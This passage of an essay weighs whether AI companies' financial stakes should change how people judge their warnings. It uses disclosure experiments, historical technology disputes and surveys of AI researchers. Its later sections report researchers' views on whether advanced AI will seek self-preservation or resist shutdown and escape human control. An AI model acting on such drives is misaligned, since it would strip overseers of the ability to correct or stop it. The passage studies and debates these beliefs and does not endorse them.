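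The results may disagree partly because Kesselheim's doctors knew the aim of the experiment. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (NEJM, 2012) reports that they knew the trials were imaginary and that the researchers were studying the effect of funding. The Dutch and French doctors did not know the aim. Kesselheim's doctors also saw all three kinds of funding, which made the contrast obvious, while the Dutch and French doctors each read a single abstract. Lacasse and Leo's clinicians read only one description too, but it listed several conflicts. This fits the earlier results, in which people reacted to a stake when it was hard to miss.

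The psychiatrists' own ties may also have affected their judgement. Those who had recently seen a drug company's representative rated the trial 0.63 points more credible than those who had not. The visits may have made them more trusting, or more trusting psychiatrists may accept more visits. Someone who works for an AI company or owns its shares might likewise judge the company's statements differently from an outsider.

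The journal's editor thought that the doctors in Kesselheim's study should have judged the trials by their methods. The NEJM post disagreed, because a company can leave an unfavourable trial unpublished or compare its drug with a weak alternative, and a reader of the report may never find out. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* agreed that trusting company-funded trials somewhat less could be rational, but said that a list of scandals doesn't show how much less to trust them or whether other funders cause less bias, a difficulty that critics of AI companies share.

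A lower opinion of research may not change what people do. Besley and colleagues cite a 2010 review that found people want to know about researchers' financial ties and worry about them, but these ties do not seem to make people much less likely to join a medical trial.

### How disclosure can backfire

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that almost every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. This seems sensible if people often fail to notice a speaker's stake, but disclosure can change the advice as well as the listener's reaction to it.

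*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people discounted biased advice too little even when they knew about the bias. Advisers who had disclosed a conflict of interest could give more biased advice than those who had kept it hidden. Some felt that they had given fair warning and were free to pursue their own interests. Others expected listeners to discount their advice, so they exaggerated to compensate. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports further studies of both reactions among advisers.

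Suppose the honest estimate of some risk is 10 percent. An adviser who secretly gains from alarm says 14 percent, and the listener believes it. If the adviser had to disclose the interest, they might say 22 percent. A listener who then discounted that figure by a quarter would end up at 16.5 percent, so the disclosure would have made the listener more sceptical but less accurate. An adviser who gains from reassurance could mislead people in the same way by understating the risk.

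In the dissertation version of the 2005 study, Cain explains why people might discount advice from someone with a conflict of interest too little. Most people think of such a conflict as a temptation to lie, so they make no allowance for honest advisers who have become biased without noticing. Patients accept that doctors in general may be biased but seldom suspect their own.

People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. In one experiment that Cain describes, people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number and then guessed the year of Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe. Their guesses moved towards the resulting number, although it obviously had nothing to do with Attila. Hubinger's 10 percent figure might influence people similarly, even if they think he has a strong motive to exaggerate.

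Disclosing a conflict of interest can also put pressure on the person being advised. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain paired 240 people in Pittsburgh as advisers and choosers. Each chooser picked one of two lotteries while the adviser watched. Lottery A had better prizes, which 98 percent of people in an earlier test had preferred. Some advisers would get a prize only if the chooser picked B. Of these, some had to tell the chooser about this interest and others had to hide it.

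| Adviser's interest | Pairs | Advisers who recommended B | Choosers who picked B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 7% | 7% |
| Hidden | 52 | 77% | 42% |
| Disclosed | 41 | 88% | 76% |

Choosers who knew about the adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but were much more likely to follow it. They could see the prizes in both lotteries, so they did not need the adviser's knowledge. They reported feeling more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain add in *Insinuation Anxiety* that people worry that rejecting the advice will look like an accusation of bias.

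Someone reading Amodei's essay at home would feel little of this pressure. Legislators who meet AI executives in person might feel more, whether those executives want stricter or looser rules. Across the six experiments in *The Burden of Disclosure*, the pressure was weaker when people could decide in private, when they could change their minds later, and when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict of interest. A legislator may therefore do better to learn about an executive's shares from a journalist than from the executive.

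Disclosing a conflict of interest can even make a speaker more persuasive. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) found that readers could take a blogger's disclosure as a sign of expertise and trust the blogger more. This happened less when readers stopped to think about the disclosure. A reader who learns that Hubinger works for Anthropic could similarly, and with some justification, take his job as evidence of expertise.

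Some experiments favour disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that these results often come from unrealistic designs, which make it unusually clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Their objection is reasonable, but the experiments in which disclosure backfires are artificial too. Real advisers may want people to come back, so Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, studied advisers who had reputations to protect, in an experiment about the value of jars of coins. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make things worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

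### Scientists who ask for action

Experts who warn of a danger often also say what should be done about it, which may make them look less impartial. Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) tested whether such recommendations reduce experts' credibility in *Controversy matters*. They showed 2,453 American adults a newspaper opinion piece in which Dr Wilson, the invented scientist in Vraga and colleagues' experiment, warned about one of the same four dangers. In some versions he only described the danger, and in others he also called for a law that was either widely acceptable or controversial.

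Asking for a law usually did not lower Wilson's credibility. On an eight-point scale, acceptable proposals raised it by 0.28 points when he discussed severe weather and by 0.29 when he discussed climate change, but had no significant effect when he discussed the other two subjects. A controversial proposal to restrict building on the coast also raised it, by 0.26 points. Only the proposal for compulsory flu vaccination lowered it, by 0.38 points.

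Participants also rated Wilson's motives. The more they thought he wanted to serve the public, the more credible they found him, by 0.26 to 0.41 points for each step on a seven-point scale. They found him less credible the more they thought he wanted to promote himself, but only by 0.08 to 0.12 points a step. Suspecting him of political motives made no significant difference after the researchers controlled for his other perceived motives. As in Vraga and colleagues' experiment, some people may have judged Wilson's motives harshly because they already disliked him.

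Scientists seem to worry about advocacy more than these results justify. Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025), in *Advocacy*, interviewed 47 climate scientists in the United States and Britain. Some feared that advocacy would make their research look biased, and some worried most about losing the respect of other scientists. Others thought warning the public was part of their job. *Advocacy* also reviews earlier studies, which suggest that climate scientists can usually support policies without losing credibility with the public, though supporting new nuclear power stations may be an exception.

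This suggests that an AI researcher would not lose much credibility by asking for safety rules that most people support. It is less clear whether this applies to Amodei, because Wilson had nothing to sell and no competitors that his proposed laws would restrain.

### A maker warning against its own product

Nearly all the experiments on financial stakes tested how people respond to good news from a source with a stake in it, such as a company's consultant who praised its foot powder or a drug company's trial that favoured its drug. The experiment by Besley and colleagues came closer to the AI case. Kellogg's was going to study a possible danger in food, but participants never learned what it found. Wilson gave warnings but had no financial stake. None of these experiments had a company warn that its own product might be catastrophic.

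The Dutch experiment comes closest to testing whether readers give extra credit to findings that go against the funder's interest. In half the abstracts, the new drug worked no better than an existing one and had important side effects. If readers give such credit, the psychiatrists should have found this bad news especially believable when a drug company had paid for the trial. They did find bad news more credible than good news (5.10 versus 4.29), but the difference was about the same whoever funded the trial. This is weak evidence against extra credit, since the psychiatrists hardly seem to have considered the funding.

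*The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) considers both a penalty for advisers who disclose a conflict of interest and a signal of altruism, which an adviser could presumably send by recommending the option that pays them less. In such cases, as with the drug smuggler, it is clear what the speaker stands to gain, but it is not clear what an AI company stands to gain from a warning.

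An experiment could test how a speaker's financial interests affect belief in claims about a technology's danger. Participants would read about an invented technology, perhaps a microbe that cleans up oil spills, and estimate the chance that it will cause a disaster. They would then read a statement that the technology is either more dangerous or safer than most people think, made by either the head of the company that makes it or a university scientist with no stake. Some participants would also read that the statement was likely to make the company money, and others that it was likely to cost the company money. Everyone would then estimate the danger again and say how much they trusted the speaker.

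If the critics of AI companies are right about how people reason, a warning should have less effect on people who think the company profits from it. If the defenders are right, a warning that costs the company money should have more effect than the same warning from the university scientist. Responses to the reassurances would show whether people treat both sides alike. Researchers could also ask for another estimate a month later, in case people remember the danger but forget who warned them.

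The researchers could also ask participants how likely the company would be to give the warning if the technology were dangerous, and how likely if it were safe. Someone who answers 80 percent and 40 percent should become more worried after the warning. If they become less worried, they are treating their dislike of the company as evidence of safety. Someone who answers 80 percent to both questions and doesn't change their estimate of the danger is consistent, even if they are wrong about the company.

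Even the simplest version would need many participants. Suppose a company's stake changed the effect of warnings and the effect of reassurances, and the two changes differed by 0.2 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 780 people in each of four groups, or 3,100 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. That is feasible, since Hoes and Gilardi had 10,800 participants in their experiments on AI headlines. A version about AI itself would be harder to interpret, because many participants would already have an opinion about what the companies gain from their warnings.

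## Whether motives predicted who was right in past technology disputes

Experiments show how people respond to a speaker's motives, but not whether those motives help predict whether the speaker is right. Testing that requires either old disputes that later evidence settled or enough similar claims to show a pattern. Medicine has the most claims to compare, because companies pay for many studies of their own products while governments and charities pay for others.

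### Studies that manufacturers pay for

Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, pooled 75 papers that had compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked, so if half of the other studies found that it worked, about 64 percent of company-sponsored studies would. They were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

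The company studies did no worse on the usual quality checks, and they were better at hiding from patients and doctors who was getting which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often. Lundh and colleagues concluded that sponsorship biases research in ways that the standard checks miss. As with the cancer drug studies that Goldman cited, the gap may be partly because companies test better products. The review counted how often results were favourable but could not count how often they were wrong. Only four of its papers compared findings about harm, too few to show whether companies understate the dangers of their products.

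Even on a pessimistic reading, the discount applied to company trials should be limited. Suppose half of all new drugs work, and independent trials give favourable results for 80 percent of the drugs that work and 20 percent of those that don't. A favourable independent trial should then raise a reader's belief that a drug works from 50 to 80 percent. If company trials gave 1.27 times as many favourable results, and all the extra ones were for drugs that don't work, a favourable company trial should still raise that belief to 63 percent.

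The bias may be larger in other fields. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable conclusion were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturer had paid for the research. None of the 16 intervention studies funded entirely by industry had an unfavourable result, compared with 7 of the other 19.

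### Alarms that critics called false

All of these sponsors profited from favorable findings. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013), written for the European Environment Agency, examined warnings instead. The agency had already published a collection of cases in which governments ignored early warnings. The collection's editors had asked industry representatives for examples of governments acting on false alarms, but received no suitable ones.

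Hansen and Tickner searched for health and environmental warnings that someone had called a false alarm, and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases, most from a few authors. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on the warning and scientists later became at least 67 percent confident that the danger did not exist.

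| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence was still uncertain | 32 |
| No government had acted on the warning | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| The dispute was about trading one risk for another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

All four false alarms were American. The government tried to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu in 1976, required cancer warnings on the sweetener saccharin, was slow to allow food irradiation, and encouraged farmers to plant extra corn in 1971 because it feared a blight.

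The list consists of accusations, not a sample of all warnings, so it does not show that only 4 in 88 warnings are false. The definitions also favour the people who gave the warnings. Acid rain counts as a real risk because it damaged some sensitive mountain forests, although most forests were not known to have suffered. A badly exaggerated warning could therefore count as a real risk. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, but it is listed under "no government had acted" because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine.

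Hansen and Tickner did not record who stood to gain from each warning. In the vaccine case, suspicion of the warner would have helped, because lawyers hoping to sue the vaccine's makers had paid Andrew Wakefield, the doctor who raised the alarm. In the swine flu case, two congressmen hinted that the programme would enrich vaccine manufacturers. Their doubt was correct, since the pandemic never came, but the manufacturers' profits were not evidence about the virus. British researchers had better evidence. They gave the virus to six volunteers, only four of whom developed even minor symptoms, and concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely.

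### Leaded petrol

In 1921 researchers at General Motors discovered that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. It soon poisoned workers in the plants that made it. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, puts the known deaths at 13 to 15 and the number who became psychotic at more than 300. At a government conference in 1925, public health scientists from Yale, Harvard and elsewhere warned that lead from car exhausts might slowly poison everyone else. Robert Kehoe, a physician working for the industry, replied that the company would stop selling leaded petrol if anyone showed an actual hazard, but not on the basis of opinion.

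This was hard to answer because most of the data at the conference came from the industry or from research it had sponsored (Nriagu, 1998, *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*). A government committee found no good grounds for a ban but urged more research, in case the harm took years to appear. On Kehoe's advice, the Public Health Service left that research to the industry. The industry built Kehoe a laboratory and paid all but one dollar a year of his salary.

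Kehoe found lead in people he considered unexposed and concluded that it occurs naturally in the body. But some of them worked in a factory that made the additive, and others, in a Mexican village, ate from dishes containing lead. Clair Patterson, a geochemist, discovered the mistake while trying to measure the age of the earth. Lead kept contaminating his samples, so he built an exceptionally clean laboratory. He compared modern samples with ancient ones and showed that modern people carried about 100 times as much lead as their distant ancestors.

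Patterson's warning cost him research funding. He later wrote that Ethyl, which sold the additive, had offered to fund his research in the hope of favourable results. After he refused, he lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. The oil industry had therefore been helping to pay for his research when he started warning about its product, which should have made him more believable.

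Someone who judged by expertise would have sided with Kehoe. He had led several professional bodies in occupational medicine, while Patterson was speaking outside his own field. Kehoe recommended publishing Patterson's 1965 paper so that readers could see its faults, and told a Senate hearing the next year that he had "more experience in this field than anyone else alive". That may well have been true, because the industry had paid him to do most of the research.

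The United States adopted a near ban on leaded petrol in 1986 and, according to the Ohio History Connection, required petrol stations to stop selling it by the end of 1995. The average level of lead in American children's blood fell from 15 micrograms per decilitre in 1978 to 3.6 twenty years later. Needleman admired Patterson and may be hard on Kehoe, but his opinion of the two men doesn't affect the blood test results.

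### Tobacco

In 1950 researchers in Britain and the United States published large studies linking smoking to lung cancer. Most of them worked at universities and hospitals and had no product to sell. The American cigarette companies replied in 1954 with a newspaper advertisement saying they believed their products were not injurious to health and promising to fund research. Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, also had doubts and suggested that the same genes might make people both smoke and develop cancer. This hypothesis was reasonable at the time, but Fisher smoked a pipe and was a paid adviser to tobacco manufacturers.

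The tobacco companies only had to persuade smokers that the safety of cigarettes was an open question. One company wrote in a 1969 internal document that "doubt is our product". Nriagu compares this strategy with Kehoe's demand for proof. Cigarette consumption per American adult kept rising until 1963, the year before the Surgeon General officially concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades.

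Motives predicted scientists' conclusions especially well in the later dispute over passive smoking. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998), in *Why review articles on the health effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions*, examined 106 reviews. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. Hansen and Tickner classified 28 alleged false alarms as real risks, including the link between passive smoking and lung cancer.

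### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different organisms into what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after a colleague worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to hold off on the experiments that seemed most dangerous. The ten included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed much of the technique.

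About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety precautions. James Watson had signed the 1974 letter, but by the time of the meeting he thought the restrictions were unnecessary. The government still took the warning seriously and issued strict rules in 1976, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted some experiments at its universities.

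The scientists who called for a pause on some recombinant DNA experiments in a 1974 letter had delayed their own research and given anyone who ignored the pause a chance to get ahead. They also stood to gain, because regulating themselves might help them avoid stricter laws. Stanford applied for a patent on the technique within months of the letter, and Herbert Boyer, one of the signers, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. These interests gave the scientists reasons to reassure the public, which makes their original warning more credible.

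Yet the danger appears to have been much smaller than the scientists feared. The government began relaxing its rules within a few years, and the technique spread to laboratories and factories around the world without causing any known epidemic. Berg and the other signers had asked for time to find out whether a disaster was possible, without predicting one. Their warning may have been sensible given what they knew, but a listener who took their sacrifice as proof of danger would have been wrong.

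### The year 2000 bug

Programmers had often stored years as two digits to save memory, so many computers could mistake 2000 for 1900. In the late 1990s consultants, software suppliers, auditors and governments warned that computers might fail worldwide on 1 January 2000. Alan Greenspan, then head of the US central bank, told Congress that he was "one of the culprits", because he had written such programs. A few sceptics thought that organisations should repair their most important systems and fix the rest only if they failed.

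Many of the people who warned about the Y2K bug also sold the repairs. Thomas (2017), who led the consulting firm Deloitte's international work on the bug for several years, says in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat partly to make money. He says some suppliers refused to certify equipment that they knew contained no clock, which forced customers to replace it. But he thinks the danger was real and the repairs succeeded.

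The economist John Quiggin, one of the sceptics, argues in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money spent on the bug, as much as $500 billion worldwide, was wasted. He thinks the sellers amplified a fear that already existed, so he does not blame the waste mainly on greed. Managers had more reason to fear blame for doing too little than for a false alarm. A manager who refused to pay for repairs risked a lawsuit if anything failed, while one who spent too much could say that the repairs had worked.

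Most of the failures that did occur were minor. A video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 for renting a film for 100 years. In the worst case Thomas describes, a computer in Britain miscalculated women's ages, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome.

### How to tell a prevented disaster from a false alarm

If people repair everything and nothing goes wrong, either the repairs worked or they were unnecessary. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated countries' efforts, concluded that nobody would ever know the full extent of the threat. But an absence of failures is much more informative about the threat in places that did little to prepare.

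Suppose someone thinks the Y2K bug was equally likely to be serious or trivial. In a country that repaired its computers thoroughly, a quiet New Year might be 90 percent likely if the bug was serious and 99 percent likely if it was trivial, so seeing one should lower the person's belief that it was serious only from 50 to 48 percent. In a country that repaired nothing, a quiet New Year might be only 10 percent likely if the bug was serious and still 99 percent likely if it was trivial, so seeing one should lower that belief from 50 to 9 percent.

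Quiggin therefore relies heavily on Italy, whose official body for dealing with the bug first met in February 1999, and on unprepared schools and small businesses, all of which had few problems. But Italy had not ignored the bug. According to figures Thomas quotes, it spent $97 per telephone line in 1999, about half the American figure of $195. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* adds that software makers distributed fixes worldwide, so people who did nothing benefited from other people's work.

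Quiggin answers that shared corrections could not have been enough if, as the warnings said, engineers had to check vast numbers of individual devices. He also asks why Australia didn't wait for other countries to solve the problem if waiting was safe. Waiting was cheaper, since the International Y2K Cooperation Center reports that the cost of repairing a line of code fell from a dollar or two in 1996 to a few pennies as automatic tools improved. This supports Quiggin's view that countries overspent, but it weakens his evidence that the danger was small, because late starters could make many repairs for little money.

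Tests run before 2000 provide better evidence. Chrysler set the clocks at one of its factories forward to 31 December 1999, and the security system would not let anyone in or out. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found date problems in about three. Such faults show that something would have failed, but not how much harm it would have done before someone fixed it. Tests can also expose exaggeration. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2 to 3 percent of the chips built into machinery to fail. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, reports that by the end of 1999 test results pointed to a rate of 0.001 percent, at least 2,000 times lower. The committee still judged the spending justified, given what people had known earlier.

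A similar date fault in 1996 shows most clearly what a warning could prevent. On the last day of that leap year, software at an aluminium plant miscounted the days and shut the plant down, damaging equipment. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its staff heard about the failure in time to override the system and avoid the damage. The damage at the first plant shows that the second plant's precautions were necessary.

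The evidence suggests that the Y2K bug would have caused many costly faults if nobody had repaired anything, but that predictions of general collapse were badly wrong. It is less clear how much of the spending on repairs was worthwhile. Most of the people who have judged it, including Quiggin, Thomas and the officials in charge, had their own record to defend.

Thomas objects that people now cite the bug as a reason to ignore expert warnings about other dangers, such as climate change. *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, a forum post by a specialist in programming tools, treats the repairs as a precedent for making AI safe. But nobody can test a future superintelligence the way engineers could test the bug's effects, by setting a clock forward.

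### Comparing the four disputes

| | Leaded petrol | Tobacco | Recombinant DNA | Year 2000 bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who warned | Public health scientists, later Patterson | Medical researchers | Scientists developing the technique | Consultants, suppliers, governments |
| Who reassured | Kehoe and the industry | Cigarette companies | Some other biologists | A few sceptics |
| Warners' stake | Patterson lost funding | Mostly reputation | Delayed their own research | Many sold repairs |
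| Reassurers' stake | Sales of the additive | Sales of cigarettes | Freedom to do research | Mostly reputation |
| Who was believed at first | Reassurers | Many smokers were unsure | Warners | Warners |
| What happened | Serious harm | Serious harm | No known epidemic | Real faults, no collapse |

A listener who always believed the side with less to gain would have been right about leaded petrol and tobacco, wrong about recombinant DNA, and half right about the year 2000 bug, a real problem that sellers of fixes exaggerated. Four cases are too few to show that this rule works, since someone tossing a coin would be right in at least two of four disputes about 69 percent of the time.

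The cases are also a biased sample because they are famous. Historians write about Kehoe and the cigarette companies because people with money at stake misled the public and did great harm. When a company correctly says that its product is safe, there is much less to write about. The companies that sold saccharin had an obvious interest in calling it safe, and scientists now generally agree that it does not cause bladder cancer in people, although it does in rats. Anyone who believed the side with less to gain would have been wrong about saccharin.

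Motives were a better guide to which way a speaker would err than to who was right. The petrol and tobacco industries understated the danger of what they sold, and people who sold Y2K repairs overstated the danger of the bug. Industry money was also a warning sign in the leaded petrol dispute decades before Patterson had the evidence, because people who profited from leaded petrol controlled nearly all the research on it.

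The recombinant DNA scientists are the only clear example here of people warning about a technology they were developing themselves. They seem to have been sincere, and they overestimated the danger. One case cannot show whether developers who warn about their own work usually overestimate its danger.

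## How far AI experts agree and how independent their judgements are

Thousands of AI researchers have answered surveys, so a listener can ask what most of them think instead of judging individual speakers by their motives. Their agreement would be strong evidence of danger or safety if they had formed their opinions independently. But they agree about less than the headlines suggest, and many of the opinions they share come from the same few sources.

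### What researchers say about extinction

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Alexander reports that 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences answered the latest survey, in 2024. Most were academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly lasting and severe disempowerment of humanity, and 72 percent thought AI safety research should be a higher priority.

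Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains their method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, mostly by describing the 2023 survey, which she calls very similar to the others. She and her colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone they could contact who had published at any of five leading conferences or in one journal. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Respondents received a payment. About 15 percent, or 2,778 people, answered. The 2024 sample was smaller.

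People who fear AI may be more likely than others to answer a survey about its future. If only 15 percent of those invited responded, and half of them gave at least 10 percent, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anything from 7.5 to 92.5 percent, though it is unlikely to be near either end. People who have hardly thought about a subject seldom answer a survey because of it, and when Grace looked only at researchers who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, their median estimate in 2023 was 5 percent, the same as for the whole sample.

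That result is evidence against the charge that the survey was biased, but it also makes the answers less impressive as expert opinion. If researchers who can barely remember thinking about the question give the same figure as everyone else, 5 percent may just be what people write when they can't rule something out. Grace doesn't treat the answers as reliable forecasts either. She values them partly because they disprove the common belief that nobody who works in AI is worried.

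The answers also depend on the wording. AI Impacts asks several versions of the extinction question and assigns them at random. In 2023, according to Kestin and Soares, the version with no time limit had a median answer of 5 percent. Its mean was 16.2 percent, because some of the 1,321 people who answered it gave very high figures. Another version, which asked about extinction or disempowerment resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI, had a median of 10 percent. Losing control is only one way AI could destroy humanity, so it can't be more likely than all the ways put together. Because the versions were assigned at random, describing a particular route to disaster probably made disaster seem more likely.

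In 2023, between 38 and 51 percent of researchers put the chance of human extinction or disempowerment at 10 percent or more, depending on the version of the question. Alexander does not say which version his 2024 figure of "over half" comes from, so it could mean that researchers had become more worried or that they had hardly changed their minds. People might also survive disempowerment, whereas Hubinger puts the chance that every human dies within a decade above 10 percent. His estimate is much more alarming than the typical researcher's.

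### A survey with a different headline

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online, and analysed 4,260 surveys completed in June and July 2024. When they asked what one thing most worried researchers about AI, only 3.4 percent of the answers concerned existential risk. Malicious use (10.6 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and jobs (7.1 percent) were all more common. On another question, 87 percent said that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

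The two surveys are compatible. A researcher can put the chance of eventual extinction at 10 percent and still worry most about fake news, which is already here. The 3.4 percent excludes answers about keeping AI under human control. O'Donovan and colleagues counted those separately, at 4.0 percent. Together the two categories make up at most 7.4 percent of the answers, so few researchers put either concern first.

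Each team has criticised the other's method. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking for a probability hides how varied and uncertain their views are. Grace replies that O'Donovan's team had a response rate of only 4 percent and reported no attempt to check how non-respondents differed from respondents. (O'Donovan and colleagues put the rate at 7.6 percent, counting everyone who started the survey.) AI Impacts has long been interested in existential risk, while O'Donovan and colleagues want policymakers to concentrate on harms that already concern the public, and each team asked a question that was likely to bring out its own concern.

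Opinions have probably moved since 2024. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. That result doesn't show how likely they think extinction is, because someone could want a slowdown over a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, or over unemployment.

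### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind the disagreement. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe.) Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for a leading AI conference, and 111 answered. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The averages for five of them were:

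| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

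Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that people could switch it off and that others exaggerated the danger. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to resist being switched off and wanted more caution. But the groups in the table were fairly close on whether advanced AI will try to preserve itself and much further apart on whether people could turn it off anyway, so the dispute may be more about human control than about AI's goals.

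Many of these experts knew little about the arguments for danger. One central argument concerns "instrumental convergence", the tendency of AIs with very different goals to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21 percent of respondents knew the idea fairly well or better, and 63 percent had at most heard of it. Those who knew it were less likely to think people overstate the risks, so Field suspects much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research.

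The evidence that unfamiliarity with the idea makes experts sceptical is weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in people's answers. The causation could also run the other way, because people who already find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it. Field asked participants to read a short passage, in most cases a warning about powerful technology, and their views barely changed, although people learn little from a single passage. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also paid for the survey. They knew less than the others about some standard machine learning methods, so the sceptics weren't the only ones with gaps in their knowledge.

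### Hinton and Bengio against LeCun

The best-known disagreement is between Hinton, Bengio and LeCun. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists their estimates of the chance of catastrophe as 10 to 20 percent for Hinton, 20 percent for Bengio and less than 0.01 percent for LeCun, so Bengio's figure is at least 2,000 times LeCun's. Ignorance of the technology can't explain the gap, because the three shared the Turing Award and together wrote a review of neural networks for Nature in 2015.

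Hinton and Bengio worry that an AI smarter than people would pursue goals its makers did not intend and seek power to achieve them. LeCun thinks today's language models lack much of what an intelligent animal has. He expects engineers to build limits into better systems as they develop them, just as they gradually made jet engines safe. Part of his optimism is therefore a prediction about how engineers and companies will behave, which is outside his field.

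A different choice of prize-winners might reverse the two-to-one count, so the count is no reason to side with Hinton and Bengio. Averaging the three estimates doesn't help much either, because a listener who wants to defer to all three still has to choose a method, and the choice changes the answer sevenfold. If Hinton's figure is 15 percent and LeCun's is 0.01 percent, the ordinary average of the three is about 12 percent. Forecasters often prefer to multiply the odds together and take the cube root, which gives very small estimates more influence and produces an average of about 1.6 percent.

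### Who counts as an expert

A forecast of extinction depends on several separate questions, and no group of experts specialises in all of them. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that companies will develop AI far smarter than people, a 25 percent chance that they won't know how to control it, and a 50 percent chance that they will use it widely anyway, with fatal results. The chance of catastrophe is then 10 percent. Someone who knows how governments and companies behave might argue that the 50 percent figure should be 20 percent, which would lower the total to 4 percent. A breakthrough in safety research that cut the 25 percent figure to 10 percent would have the same effect.

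The people who build the most advanced models should know most about how fast AI is improving. Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers to take part in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. Those at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to AI that could do such research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One company researcher said that colleagues had seen many objections turn out to be false over the years. More sceptical participants pointed out that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they have to impress investors.

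A year later, Amodei wrote that AI systems were speeding up the development of their successors, roughly as the company researchers had expected. Working close to the technology probably helped them forecast its abilities, but it's less clear that it helps them forecast extinction. In 2023, Grace found median estimates of at least 5 percent among researchers in both industry and academia, which fits Alexander's claim that people outside the companies are just as worried. However, most conference authors who work in industry don't build the most advanced models.

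Safety researchers have spent the most time studying whether people can control AI, but few of them, or of the staff at safety groups, would have entered the field if they had thought the danger was remote. Similarly, engineers who fear AI may choose not to work on it, which would make the remaining engineers less worried than their knowledge justifies.

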